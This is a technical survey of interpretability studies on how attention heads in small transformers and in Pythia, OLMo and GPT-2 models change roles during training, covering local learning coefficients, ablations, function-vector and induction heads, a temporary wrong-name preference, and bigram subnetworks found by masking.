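The earlier paper tracked the bigram stage with a bigram score, the average cross-entropy between the bigram distribution of the training data and the model's predictions at 5,000 positions. The lowest possible score is the entropy of the bigram distribution, which a perfect bigram model would reach.

The model can predict bigrams using only the direct path from the current token to the output. It has no MLP layers to store multigrams, so it has to use its attention heads for them. The heads that later perform induction therefore come from the same small set as those that memorise sequences.

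### The local learning coefficient

Ablation shows how much a head matters, but not how much information its weights hold. For that, Wang and colleagues used the local learning coefficient, a measure of how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss low. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the checkpoint. The coefficient is

λ = −log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to zero

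Halving the tolerated error ε divides the volume by 2 to the power λ. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the allowed range of w is proportional to √ε. Halving ε divides that range by √2, so λ is ½. If the loss doesn't depend on a weight, that weight adds nothing to λ, so a completely dormant head would have a coefficient of zero.

Nobody can compute such a volume directly for a real network, so the researchers estimate λ by changing the weights at random:

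λ̂ = nβ × (average loss after random changes − loss at the checkpoint)

They draw each changed set of weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·ℓ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖²)

where ℓ is the loss and w\* is the checkpoint. The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps them close to the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 200, and took four runs of 200 noisy gradient steps from each checkpoint. A coefficient of 30 therefore means that the random changes raised the loss by 1 on average.

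For the loss w², the formula gives the right answer of ½ if γ is zero, because the average of w² is then 1/60 and the formula multiplies it by 30. With γ at 200, the estimate falls to about 0.12 because the changed weights stay too close to the checkpoint to cover the whole allowed range. The estimate therefore undercounts weights that affect the loss only weakly. If a head's coefficient falls, the head may hold fewer patterns, or the same patterns may have less influence on the loss.

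The measure is called "refined" when it covers only part of the network or a particular kind of data. The researchers measure one head by changing only that head's weights, and they measure what it contributes on computer code by computing the loss on code.

These refined coefficients agree fairly well with other evidence. Wang and colleagues used ablation to count the distinct sequences associated with each multigram head, and the counts explained about 80 per cent of the variation in the heads' final coefficients within each layer. The model's two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, ended with nearly the same coefficient on the Pile, but 1:6 had a clearly higher one on code. Ablating 1:6 did the most damage to repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code.

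But Wang and colleagues point out that the coefficient can be seen as a kind of ablation, since it measures the damage done by disturbing a component. So, like other ablations, it can make a vestigial head look necessary when a fixed counterweight cancels the head's effect.

### What the heads know about simple multigrams

A transformer with one attention layer can learn bigrams and simple multigrams but can't combine heads from different layers. Wang and colleagues trained one on the same data as their two-layer model, then measured the two-layer model's loss against the one-layer model's predictions instead of the actual next tokens. This loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when they agree. A head's coefficient then reflects how much its weights contribute to predictions that a one-layer model could make.

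Early in training, each head's coefficient on the one-layer targets was similar to its coefficient on real text. The two began to diverge around the third stage, when previous-token heads formed. Wang and colleagues interpret the divergence to mean that information about simple multigrams decreased, in relative terms, in all the heads.

The decrease was largest in the first-layer multigram heads and in the heads that ended up as previous-token, current-token or induction heads (a current-token head attends almost entirely to the token it is on). In the second-layer multigram heads, the coefficient on the one-layer targets rose during the third stage and fell only in the last, much less steeply.

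Part of this decrease may be an artefact. The estimator assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, where any small change to the weights increases the loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely during training. The problem is more serious with one-layer targets, because the two-layer model's predictions diverge from them as training continues. Some changes to its weights then bring it closer to the one-layer model, and the sampling procedure favours those changes.

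In a simple case, where the loss has slope g along a weight and negligible curvature, that weight contributes −(nβ·g)²/γ to the estimate, or −4.5g² with the settings used here. The coefficient could therefore fall as soon as the two models' predictions differ, even if no head had lost any information. Wang and colleagues claim only that the order of the heads is probably right, not that the absolute values are accurate. The difference between the layers is therefore better evidence than the general decrease, although the slopes could also differ between heads.

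### Head roles at step 8,500 and step 50,000

Ablating heads at two checkpoints gives more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its average and searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program then checked whether each token completed an induction pattern, a pair of brackets or a similar construction, a sequence with gaps, or an ordinary n-gram. The last column of the table lists the condition that best fits each group of heads, as far as the evidence allows.

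| Heads | Main role at step 8,500 | Main role at step 50,000 | Most likely condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 and 0:4 | Simple multigrams | Previous-token heads | Reused for a new job |
| 1:6 and 1:7 | Simple multigrams | Induction heads | Reused for a new job |
| 0:5 | Simple multigrams | Current-token head, purpose unclear | Probably reused, possibly decaying |
| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 and 0:7 | Simple multigrams | Multigrams, partly by supplying the second layer | Reused, with some of the old content displaced |
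| 1:0 to 1:5 | Simple multigrams | Multigrams, including more complex ones | Reused for the old job and a harder one |

The previous-token heads may have needed little change in where they attend. To complete a three-token sequence, a head can attend to the previous token and directly raise the logit of the next token. Induction needs the same attention, but a second-layer head then has to use what the first-layer head writes. In line with this, ablating heads 0:1 and 0:4 became more damaging during the fourth stage, when the induction heads formed. The previous-token heads may also have kept some of their old output.

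Head 1:7 became an induction head several thousand steps before head 1:6 did, so for a time the model used one second-layer head for induction while the other had not yet switched.

Head 0:5 is harder to classify. The damage from ablating it grew from the end of the second stage, peaked in the fourth and then declined. Its connection to the second-layer multigram heads strengthened sharply towards the end of the fourth stage and weakened just as sharply early in the fifth. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand its role. It may have served a temporary arrangement in the middle of training and been losing importance when training stopped. Training for longer would show whether its contribution continues to shrink.

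None of the sixteen heads looks dormant, since their final coefficients are all well above zero. Cancellation is harder to rule out, because no reported ablation removes a head together with others that might counteract it. Replacing a head's output with its average can also miss a constant output that offsets another head's.

### Why the first-layer multigram heads lose information

The decrease in the first-layer multigram heads is surprising because ablations link these heads to multigrams throughout training. If their function stayed the same, they should have kept the information it requires.

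A head can remain a "multigram head" while the sequences it predicts change. At step 8,500, ablating head 0:7 mainly damaged the completion of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". It also affected "than", which the model builds from the tokens "th" and "an", in comparisons with "more". By the end of training, the tokens most affected by ablating 0:7 included none of those word completions, and head 1:1 had taken over the comparisons. Head 0:7 now mattered most for closing brackets and quotation marks, much like head 1:5 in the second layer.

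The prediction of another sequence also moved between layers. Head 0:0 at first helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 did this, although it had shown no sign of doing so at step 8,500. Head 0:0 still predicted "ago", but only as the end of a longer word, such as "Santiago" or "archipelago".

Wang and colleagues attribute these changes to a division of labour between the layers. In their account, the heads in both layers memorise simple multigrams independently until around the end of the third stage. The first-layer heads then lose some of those sequences and start passing information to the second-layer heads, which specialise in more complex patterns. The researchers call this combination a multigram circuit.

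They tested the new connection on sentences with brackets by replacing the first-layer multigram heads' outputs with averages, but only in the input to head 1:5, so that the heads' other effects were unchanged. When quotation marks were nested inside parentheses, this raised the loss on the closing symbols from about the time the account predicts. With plain parentheses, it raised the loss somewhat in the fourth stage but had little effect by the end of training. Head 1:5 therefore needs the first layer for the nested pattern, which is good evidence that the older heads are still used and not just present.

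The weights show the same change. Wang and colleagues computed a composition score for each pair of heads in different layers:

‖M·W_OV‖ / (‖M‖·‖W_OV‖)

The matrix W_OV determines what the first-layer head writes, and the second-layer head uses the matrix M to match queries with keys. The score is high when the second-layer head's keys depend strongly on the directions the first-layer head writes in. Among multigram heads, the scores fell during the second stage and then rose together during the fourth, while the scores between first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads fell. This result does not depend on ablation or the local learning coefficient, so it is a useful check on both.

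#### Whether the old sequences are gone

These results are stronger evidence that the first-layer multigram heads gained a new function than that they stopped contributing to their old sequences. The list of the 1,000 most affected tokens gives only their relative ranking, so if head 0:7 became very important for brackets, "Fitzgerald" could drop off the list even if the head contributed as much to it as before.

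The coefficient on the one-layer targets suggests a real loss, but it is subject to the problem with slopes described above. The ablations and the coefficient have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes some loss likely. We can't tell from them how much of the old content remains, or whether training overwrote it or let it shrink.

Researchers could check directly for the old sequences by ablating head 0:7 at both checkpoints and comparing how much worse the model gets at the same early trigrams. In an attention-only model, they could also multiply the head's output matrix by the model's embedding and output matrices to see how strongly attending to one token raises the logit of another, ignoring the rescaling by normalisation. If the head still raised the old logits at step 50,000, the sequences would have survived in its weights. If it didn't, the head would have been reused as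 a unit and its earlier contents lost.

### Other runs and larger models

Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three more random seeds. Every run produced one current-token head and at least one previous-token head and one induction head, and the other heads appeared to be multigram heads. The coefficients of the multigram heads always began to decline after the second stage. The stages were less consistent, because some runs lacked the fall in the whole model's coefficient that is used to identify the third stage. The detailed comparison of roles at steps 8,500 and 50,000 comes from the original run, so it is unclear how often heads change roles in the same way.

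In the 2025 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also tried the method on Pythia 70M. Using coefficients measured on code, they identified the model's previous-token head and most of its induction heads. This suggests that the measure works in a larger model with MLP layers, but it doesn't show that those heads began by predicting multigrams.

The small model's design probably makes reuse more likely. The model has only sixteen heads, which must handle all of its longer memorised sequences, so a new mechanism can hardly form without taking over a head that already has a function. A model with hundreds of heads and with MLP layers could build its induction circuit from heads that never learned multigrams and leave the early multigram heads in place, whether or not they remain useful.

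## Attention heads that change role in Pythia and OLMo

Some attention heads change roles during training in Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. Some heads that first copy repeated tokens later represent which task the model is doing or the meaning of a whole word. In one Pythia model, a set of heads that promotes the wrong name early in training later helps the model choose the right one. These findings are mostly evidence that heads are reused. How much of their old job they still do is much less clear, because researchers have rarely tested them on it at the end of training.

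### Why early checkpoints matter

The Pythia models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. Each has 154 checkpoints, saved at initialization, at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion.

Language models form some mechanisms very early in training. Induction heads appear in Pythia near step 1,000, and Pythia 160M's preference for the wrong name is strongest at step 2,000, after 1.4 per cent of training. A suite whose first checkpoint came at step 5,000 would miss both events. That checkpoint would already show the later solution, with no sign that a different one came first.

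Even Pythia's checkpoints are widely spaced. In the 160M model, the share of one head's attention that goes to a particular token rises from 0.9 to 85 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) measured this jump in *Copying Before Suppression*. They also trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 50 steps around the transition.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates how gaps in checkpoint coverage limit what a study can show. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) excluded OLMo because checkpoints were missing at the time. Dahiya and Blondin tested OLMo-1B only at step 1,000 and at the end of training, so their results show that its behaviour changed, but not when it changed or how far its accuracy fell in between.

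### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Some attention heads write a vector, called a function vector, that represents the task a prompt demonstrates. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", for example, a model has to infer that the task is to give the opposite of each word. Adding the function vector for this task to a prompt without useful examples makes the model give opposites there too.

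Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models. They also followed both types through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. They gave every head two scores:

- The *induction score* uses a string of 50 random tokens that appears twice. At each token of the second copy, it measures the share of attention that the head gives to the token that came next in the first copy.
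- The *function-vector score* uses prompts with ten worked examples. The researchers averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task, then shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer showed the task. The score is the rise in the right answer's probability when this average replaces the head's output in a shuffled prompt.

Induction scores rose sharply near step 1,000, then levelled off or declined. Function-vector scores began to rise near step 16,000 and kept rising until the end. Many heads that finished with high function-vector scores had earlier had induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Heads that finished as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout, so the change went in only one direction.

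#### What the converted heads keep

The converted heads probably keep some induction behaviour, but the published figures don't show how much. In most of the 12 finished models, the top 2 per cent of heads by function-vector score are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place, well outside the top 2 per cent for induction, which is about 20 heads. Most heads do very little induction, so a head can reach this rank with a low score. The percentiles also cover every function-vector head, including those that never did much induction.

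A head whose induction score has fallen may still have the weights for induction. Its attention shares add up to one, so if training gives it something else to attend to, the score falls even if the old match between repeated tokens is as strong as before.

Yin and Steinhardt's ablations show that the finished models use function-vector heads. The pair removed groups of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with examples in the prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. The researchers then repeated the test, sparing any head that scored in the top 2 per cent for the other type. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot.

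Fully converted heads should be among the function-vector heads removed in this second test, so they are probably useful in their new role. But there is no ablation of these heads alone, and no test of whether removing them impairs the copying of repeated random tokens. There is also no ablation at an early checkpoint to show whether they contributed to copying then.

These models still perform induction, although the heads that take part in it have changed. A model's loss is usually lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, because it has more context to use. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this benefit more than removing function-vector heads did.

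Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. In support of this, accuracy on tasks with examples starts to improve when induction heads appear, about 15,000 steps before function-vector heads do. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so a head can learn this role without first being an induction head.

They also consider whether converted heads do both induction and function-vector work, which would spread their attention more thinly. They find this hard to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that do little induction. That damage is a good argument against function vectors depending on induction in the same head, but a converted head could still do some of each.

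### From copying tokens to copying words

Attention heads may change in a similar way between two kinds of induction. Language models often split a word into several tokens, such as "w", "ax" and "wing" for "waxwing". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a word and copy the word as a unit.

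To identify them, the researchers took a head's output from a prompt in which a sequence repeats and inserted it into a prompt in which nothing repeats. If this raised the probability of the next random token, the head got a high token-copying score. For the concept-copying score, they inserted the output just before a word or name and measured the probability of the word's second token one position later, where the prompt already contained the first. A head that raises this probability probably carries information about the whole word.

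Token induction heads and concept induction heads have different functions in fully trained models. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the top token induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. Ablating the top concept induction heads damaged translation but not the copying of nonsense. With 32 token induction heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly.

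Feucht and colleagues also tracked both scores through the training of two models. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the heads that ended up best at copying whole words had earlier scored high on copying single tokens. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. OLMo-2-7B trained on 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Pythia-6.9B, so its heads had longer to change, but the models also differ in their training data. The published curves cover only the top four heads of each kind in each model, which is too few to show how common the change is.

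The conversions in these two studies might partly overlap. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues examined, the same head had the highest concept-copying and function-vector scores, and the two scores were weakly correlated in all four of their models. But the roles are distinct. When the researchers moved head outputs from one translation prompt to another, concept induction heads changed which word the model produced, and function-vector heads changed the language it used.

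A head that switches from copying tokens to copying words might keep most of its mechanism, because both tasks involve finding an earlier match and copying something from near it. Reusing that mechanism would be easier than building a new head. In Llama-2-7B, some heads attend both to the next token and to the end of the next word. Comparing the head's weights before and after the switch would test whether it kept the mechanism.

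### The same algorithm with different heads

A head can also lose its function without any change in how the network solves the task. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their four tasks uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They estimated how much the model's loss would change if a given connection carried its value from a prompt with a different answer. They then ranked the connections by this estimate and searched for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that achieves at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance.

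In the finished Pythia 160M, the circuit for this task has three steps:

1. Induction heads supply the information that "John" has already occurred.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the repeated subject) pass this information on.
3. Name-mover heads use it to attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each step of the circuit at successive checkpoints. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. They did not change dramatically after the circuit had formed.

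The heads performing the steps were less stable. Head 4:6 (layer 4, head 6) began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,900, and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion tokens, or step 14,000. Head 5:9 was the model's main successor head, a head that raises the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11:0 began to show more of it. Circuits in larger models generally kept more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next.

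#### What becomes of the heads that leave

The main analysis doesn't follow heads 4:6 and 5:9 after they lose these functions. A head leaves a circuit when its connections no longer rank among those needed for 80 per cent of performance on one task. It might then be dormant or decaying, or it might serve a different task.

It seems less likely that the head still pushes strongly towards one name and another component cancels it with a fixed opposing effect. The method ranks connections by the absolute size of their effects, so both the head and the opposing component would rank high and should have stayed in the circuit.

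The algorithm's stability is also weak evidence about whether vestiges remain from before the circuit formed, because Tigges and colleagues began these measurements only when every type of head was present. They counted a head only if ablating it made performance worse, which excludes any leftover head that still promotes the wrong name.

Circuits can also differ in structure between models. The circuit in Pythia 160M follows a similar overall algorithm to those in the larger models but lacks their duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. Dahiya and Blondin found in 2026 that two separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small both developed a head that suppresses the repeated name, head 10:10 in one copy and 10:7 in the other.

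The difference in head numbering between the two copies means little, because heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training. A role moving from one head to another within a single run is more informative, because the heads' weights or inputs must have changed. But it doesn't show that the network has adopted a new solution.

### A period of choosing the wrong name

For a period early in training, Pythia models do worse than chance on the name task. Dahiya and Blondin compared only the logits of the two names in the sentence, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Pythia 160M's accuracy fell to 31.7 per cent at step 2,000 before rising to near 100 per cent. The logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's, rose from −0.75 at step 2,000 to +3.79 at the end of training.

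Nine other 160M runs, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all had the same dip. Their accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7 per cent. Loss on ordinary text nevertheless fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

However, the early preference is between two unlikely answers. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M gives the repeated name a probability of 2.4 per cent and the correct name 1.2 per cent. On nearly 99 per cent of prompts, its top prediction is neither name.

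#### Heads that copy the repeated name

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one head at a time and kept the heads whose replacement favoured the correct name. They kept 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M. On new prompts, they replaced the chosen heads' outputs at the final position with averages from prompts in which no name repeats. The logit difference improved by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.

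The choice of heads matters in Pythia 160M. In a separate comparison, replacing the 21 chosen heads improved the logit difference by 1.09. Replacing any of 200 sets of other heads from the same layers, matched for where they attend and what they write, improved it by no more than 0.06. The result was much less clear in the separately trained copy, where the best matched set did almost as well as the chosen one.

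These results show that the heads are harmful, but not that they copy names. To test for copying, the researchers changed only what the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, replacing it with the content for another name. In Pythia 160M, the original name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by 2.3, so the heads copy the name at that position.

#### The suppressing head

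In the fully trained Pythia 160M, head 8:9 contributes more to the correct preference than any other head. It gives 93 per cent of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. At step 2,000, when accuracy is lowest, it gives that token only 0.9 per cent of its attention and has almost no direct effect on the name's logit.

The researchers then transplanted this head by copying its query, key, value and output weights from the end of training into the model at its lowest point, leaving everything else unchanged. They did the same for the main suppressing heads in the two larger models.

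| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step with the lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy at that step | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy with the transplanted head | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Logit difference at that step | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Logit difference with the transplanted head | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Logit difference at the end of training | +3.79 | +3.09 | +3.23 |
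| Share of the total improvement recovered | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

Transplanting eight other heads together recovered at most 10.7 per cent, so weights don't help just because they come from a late checkpoint. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in Pythia 160M raised accuracy only to 36.3 per cent, so the early head was not simply a weaker version of the final one. Suppression is only part of the mature solution, since adding eight heads that promote the correct name brought the recovery in Pythia 410M to 88.1 per cent.

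The transplanted head works because the early model already computes much of the information the head needs. The later solution comes to depend on some of this information. At step 2,000, disrupting Pythia 160M's residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name improves the logit difference by 0.92, but the same disruption at the end of training worsens it by 4.13. OLMo-1B shows the same reversal in a similar test, from a tiny improvement of 0.04 early in training to a loss of 5.14 at the end.

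Other tasks gave mixed results. On a factual-recall task with a competing answer, accuracy fell from 56.7 per cent at step 512 to 8.3 per cent at step 3,000, then recovered to 91.7 per cent. A head that later suppressed the competing answer had almost no effect during the dip. Subject–verb agreement showed no reversal.

### Do the early heads still copy?

Dahiya and Blondin report the name-substitution test only for the points of lowest accuracy, so there is no direct evidence on whether the early heads still copy names at the end of training. They also measured how much harm the same heads cause at later checkpoints by replacing the heads' outputs, and found that the benefit of doing so was much smaller and no longer consistent.

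In the released Pythia 160M, the original set of copying heads eventually became helpful, so by the standard used for vestiges, the set as a whole counts as reused, at least on this task. The set apparently remained harmful in the separately trained copy, so the outcome may depend on the training run.

The heads that became helpful may still be copying. A head that copies whatever name it attends to could go from harmful to helpful just by shifting its attention from "John", the wrong name, to "Mary", the right one.

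Tigges and colleagues also analysed Pythia 160M. If both studies used the same release and head numbering, heads 4:6 and 5:9 belong to the early copying set. Head 4:6 stopped acting as a name mover around step 14,000, so it may have stopped copying names. But Tigges and colleagues scored heads within the circuit, so a sudden drop in a head's score could also mean that it had left the circuit but could still copy. Head 5:9 was among the strongest promoters of the repeated name at step 2,000 and was also the main successor head for part of training.

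Repeating the name-substitution test on the same 21 heads at later checkpoints would answer the question. If changing the name at the first mention no longer changed the logits, the heads would have stopped copying from there. The researchers would also need to replace the correct name where it appears, in case the heads had only switched their attention to it.

### A possible cancelled vestige

The strongest hint of cancellation comes from an experiment in which Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at one position in the sentence, in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia 160M, with random vectors of the same length. The table gives the resulting change in the logit difference. A positive number means the disruption helped.

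| Position disrupted | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| First mention of the repeated name | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| Token after the first mention | −0.82 | −4.45 |
| Second mention of the repeated name | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| Correct name | −3.54 | −9.06 |

Disrupting the first mention helps by about 2 logits at both stages. In the finished model, the information there still favours the wrong name, but other components outweigh it and the model answers correctly. This is the result to expect if the early copying survived and later suppression cancelled it.

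Removing the copying helped about as much at the end of training as it did at step 2,000, which suggests that the suppression is mostly fixed. If suppression weakened whenever copying did, the benefit should have been smaller at the end of training. Mostly fixed suppression would make sense for head 8:9, because it attends mainly to the second mention, which this experiment did not change.

However, the experiment can't show that the early copying heads are the source of the remaining push towards the wrong name, because replacing the residual stream affects every component that reads from that position, including any that formed later. The copying set in this model had become helpful by the end of training, so most of that push probably comes from elsewhere.

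The push may also be a working part of the mature solution. In ordinary text, a name that has already appeared is often a good guess for a later one, so a model could do well by promoting all the recent names and then suppressing one that doesn't fit the sentence. The copying would then be harmful on the name task but useful in general, so it would not be a vestige.

A toy experiment by Dahiya and Blondin makes this explanation more plausible. They trained small transformers on three-symbol sequences whose answer was usually the last symbol. In 2 to 10 per cent of the examples, the first and last symbols matched and the answer was the middle one. All ten networks fell below chance on these exceptions at some point in training, so a common copying rule and a rarer exception are enough to produce a dip. The copying rule never became obsolete in these networks, because it remained correct for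 most of the data.

The name task can't show whether the copying is a leftover or a useful general rule, because the repeated name is always the wrong answer. A better test would include sentences in which the repeated name is correct, and would ablate the components that copy from the first mention, both alone and together with head 8:9. If removing them all made no difference on either kind of sentence, the copying and its suppression would only be cancelling each other out. If the model got worse on sentences where the repeated name is correct, the copying would still be in use.

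## Masking experiments that look for the old solution in the finished network

Studies that follow attention heads through training can miss an old solution that survives in weights the researchers didn't track. In a masking experiment, researchers instead choose something the network used to do and search the finished network for a small set of weights that still does it. They have found such sets for bigram prediction in language models and for a word-order rule in small models of grammar. But a flexible search can also assemble a bigram predictor from random weights, so finding one is weak evidence that the old mechanism survived. Removing the same weights from the full network is a better test, and in language models it does severe damage.

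### Training a mask over frozen weights

A mask assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every weight, and each weight is multiplied by its number when the network runs. In a finished mask, every number is 0 or 1, so the mask selects a subnetwork. Trying every finished mask is impossible, since even 100 weights allow about 10³⁰ finished masks.

Continuous sparsification finds a good mask by gradient descent. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, gave each weight a score s and set its mask value to

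σ(βs) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

The sharpness β starts at 1 and rises during training. While β is small, the mask value changes smoothly with the score s, so the gradient shows whether keeping more of the weight would lower the loss. As β grows, the mask value approaches 1 for positive scores and 0 for negative scores. For example, a score of 0.03 gives a mask value of 0.51 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 150.

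Savarese and colleagues trained the weights along with the mask because they wanted smaller networks. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, instead froze the weights of already trained networks, so the mask could keep or drop weights but not change them. They also inverted each mask to remove the subnetwork it had selected and keep everything else. In both image and language models, removing the subnetwork for one part of a task often left performance on another part largely intact.

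Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen used the frozen-weight version in *Bigram Subnetworks*. Their loss was

Loss = cross-entropy(P, masked model) + λ · ‖M‖₁ / |M|

where P is the bigram distribution and M is the mask. The cross-entropy is lowest when the masked model's predictions match P. The second term is λ times the average mask value, which in a finished mask is the share of weights kept. (This λ has nothing to do with weight decay.) With λ at zero, most masks kept about half the weights, because most weights made little difference either way. Higher values force the mask to drop them.

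The mask covered the attention and MLP layers. It always left the embedding matrix, the output matrix and the normalisation parameters in place.

### Bigram subnetworks in Pythia and GPT-2

Chang and Bergen judged a subnetwork by its surprisals, meaning its loss on each token. In all eight Pythia and GPT-2 models they tested, the best subnetwork's surprisals correlated at 0.96 or higher with those of a bigram model. For the full models, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.74.

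The correlation levelled off at about 10 million weights regardless of model size. This makes sense if the subnetwork stores bigram statistics, since the number of common word pairs depends on the language, not the model. Much smaller subnetworks reached nearly the same correlation. The table lists the ones Chang and Bergen analysed in most detail.

| Model | Weights covered by the mask | Weights kept | Share kept | Correlation with bigrams |
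|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 84.9 million | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.953 |
| Pythia 1B | 805 million | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.959 |
| GPT-2 small | 84.9 million | 0.9 million | 1.1% | 0.952 |
| GPT-2 large | 708 million | 0.7 million | 0.10% | 0.946 |

At every checkpoint, the first MLP layer contains the largest share of the subnetwork's weights. This suits bigram prediction, which needs only the current token. By the end of training, 17.9 per cent of the subnetwork in Pythia 1B is in attention layers, mostly in the matrices that determine what a head writes.

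Chang and Bergen also trained masks at 16 checkpoints of Pythia 1B. The subnetworks reproduced bigrams best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had been closest to bigram predictions. So the model probably kept learning bigrams while its own predictions were moving away from them.

After step 4,000, the bigram predictor became less compact. Chang and Bergen estimate that 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000, the end of training. The share of variance that the subnetwork fails to explain rises from about 10 to 16 per cent. They suggest that training "partially exapted" the weights, a biological term for putting an old trait to a new use. If a weight has also come to serve subtler predictions, its value is a compromise between the two uses, and the mask needs more weights to recover clean bigram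 predictions.

Changes in the embeddings could produce the same decline, because the masks leave the embedding and output matrices in place and training continues to change those matrices. Combining the layers from step 143,000 with the embeddings from step 4,000, or the reverse, would show whether the layers or the embeddings made the bigrams harder to extract.

#### Why the ablations point to reuse

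A finished model performs very badly without its bigram subnetwork. With that subnetwork removed, GPT-2 large continued the prompt "This is a sentence that" with only line breaks. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from each part of the network had almost no effect on the loss, and the model still wrote fluent English.

This rules out dormancy and decay, since removing a dormant or nearly vanished mechanism should do little harm. Removing a mechanism whose output is cancelled by a fixed opposing signal could do harm, but reuse seems much more likely, because cancellation would mean that the rest of the network undoes bigram scores that are useful for prediction.

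Chang and Bergen give a plausible account of what the weights do now. At each layer, they fitted one linear map from the activations to the original token embeddings and another to the final activations, then measured how far each map rotates its input. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increases the rotation back to the current token from 0 to 56 degrees and reduces the rotation to the output from 70.5 to 46 degrees. The layer thus converts a representation of the current token into something closer to a prediction of the next.

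The bigram subnetworks reproduce much of this conversion, and random subnetworks reproduce far less. Every later layer reads the converted stream, so removing the subnetwork gives them all unfamiliar input, which may be why the damage is so severe. If so, the later layers depend on the subnetwork's weights, whether or not the finished model needs the bigram scores themselves.

Another of Chang and Bergen's arguments is less convincing. They trained masks to imitate the full model with as few weights as possible. In Pythia 1B, the resulting subnetwork had only 0.93 per cent of the weights but contained 38 per cent of the bigram subnetwork, an overlap 15 times greater than chance. But a subnetwork this small can't imitate the full model well, and its predictions were closer to bigram predictions than to the full model's. The searches for the two subnetworks therefore had nearly the same target,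 so they should find many of the same weights.

The comparison with random subnetworks also controlled only for the number of weights in each part of the network, not for their size. If the mask tends to keep large weights, removing them would damage the network more than removing random ones, whatever their function.

The masks don't establish that the weights are old, because Chang and Bergen trained a new mask at every checkpoint and compared the masks by layer, not weight by weight. The bigram predictor at step 143,000 might share few weights with the one at step 4,000. Applying the step-4,000 mask to the final weights would test this with little compute.

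### What a mask finds in an untrained network

Chang and Bergen ran the same search on networks with random weights, which can't contain any trace of earlier training. The table gives the correlations with bigram surprisal when λ was zero, with no limit on how many weights the mask could keep.

| Network searched | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| Entirely random | 0.787 | 0.896 |
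| Random layers with trained embedding and output matrices | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| Trained embedding and output matrices with no layers | 0.305 | 0.628 |

Masking works as well on random layers placed between trained embeddings as it does on trained layers. The embeddings can't implement the old solution alone, so the mask must be creating the missing part from random weights.

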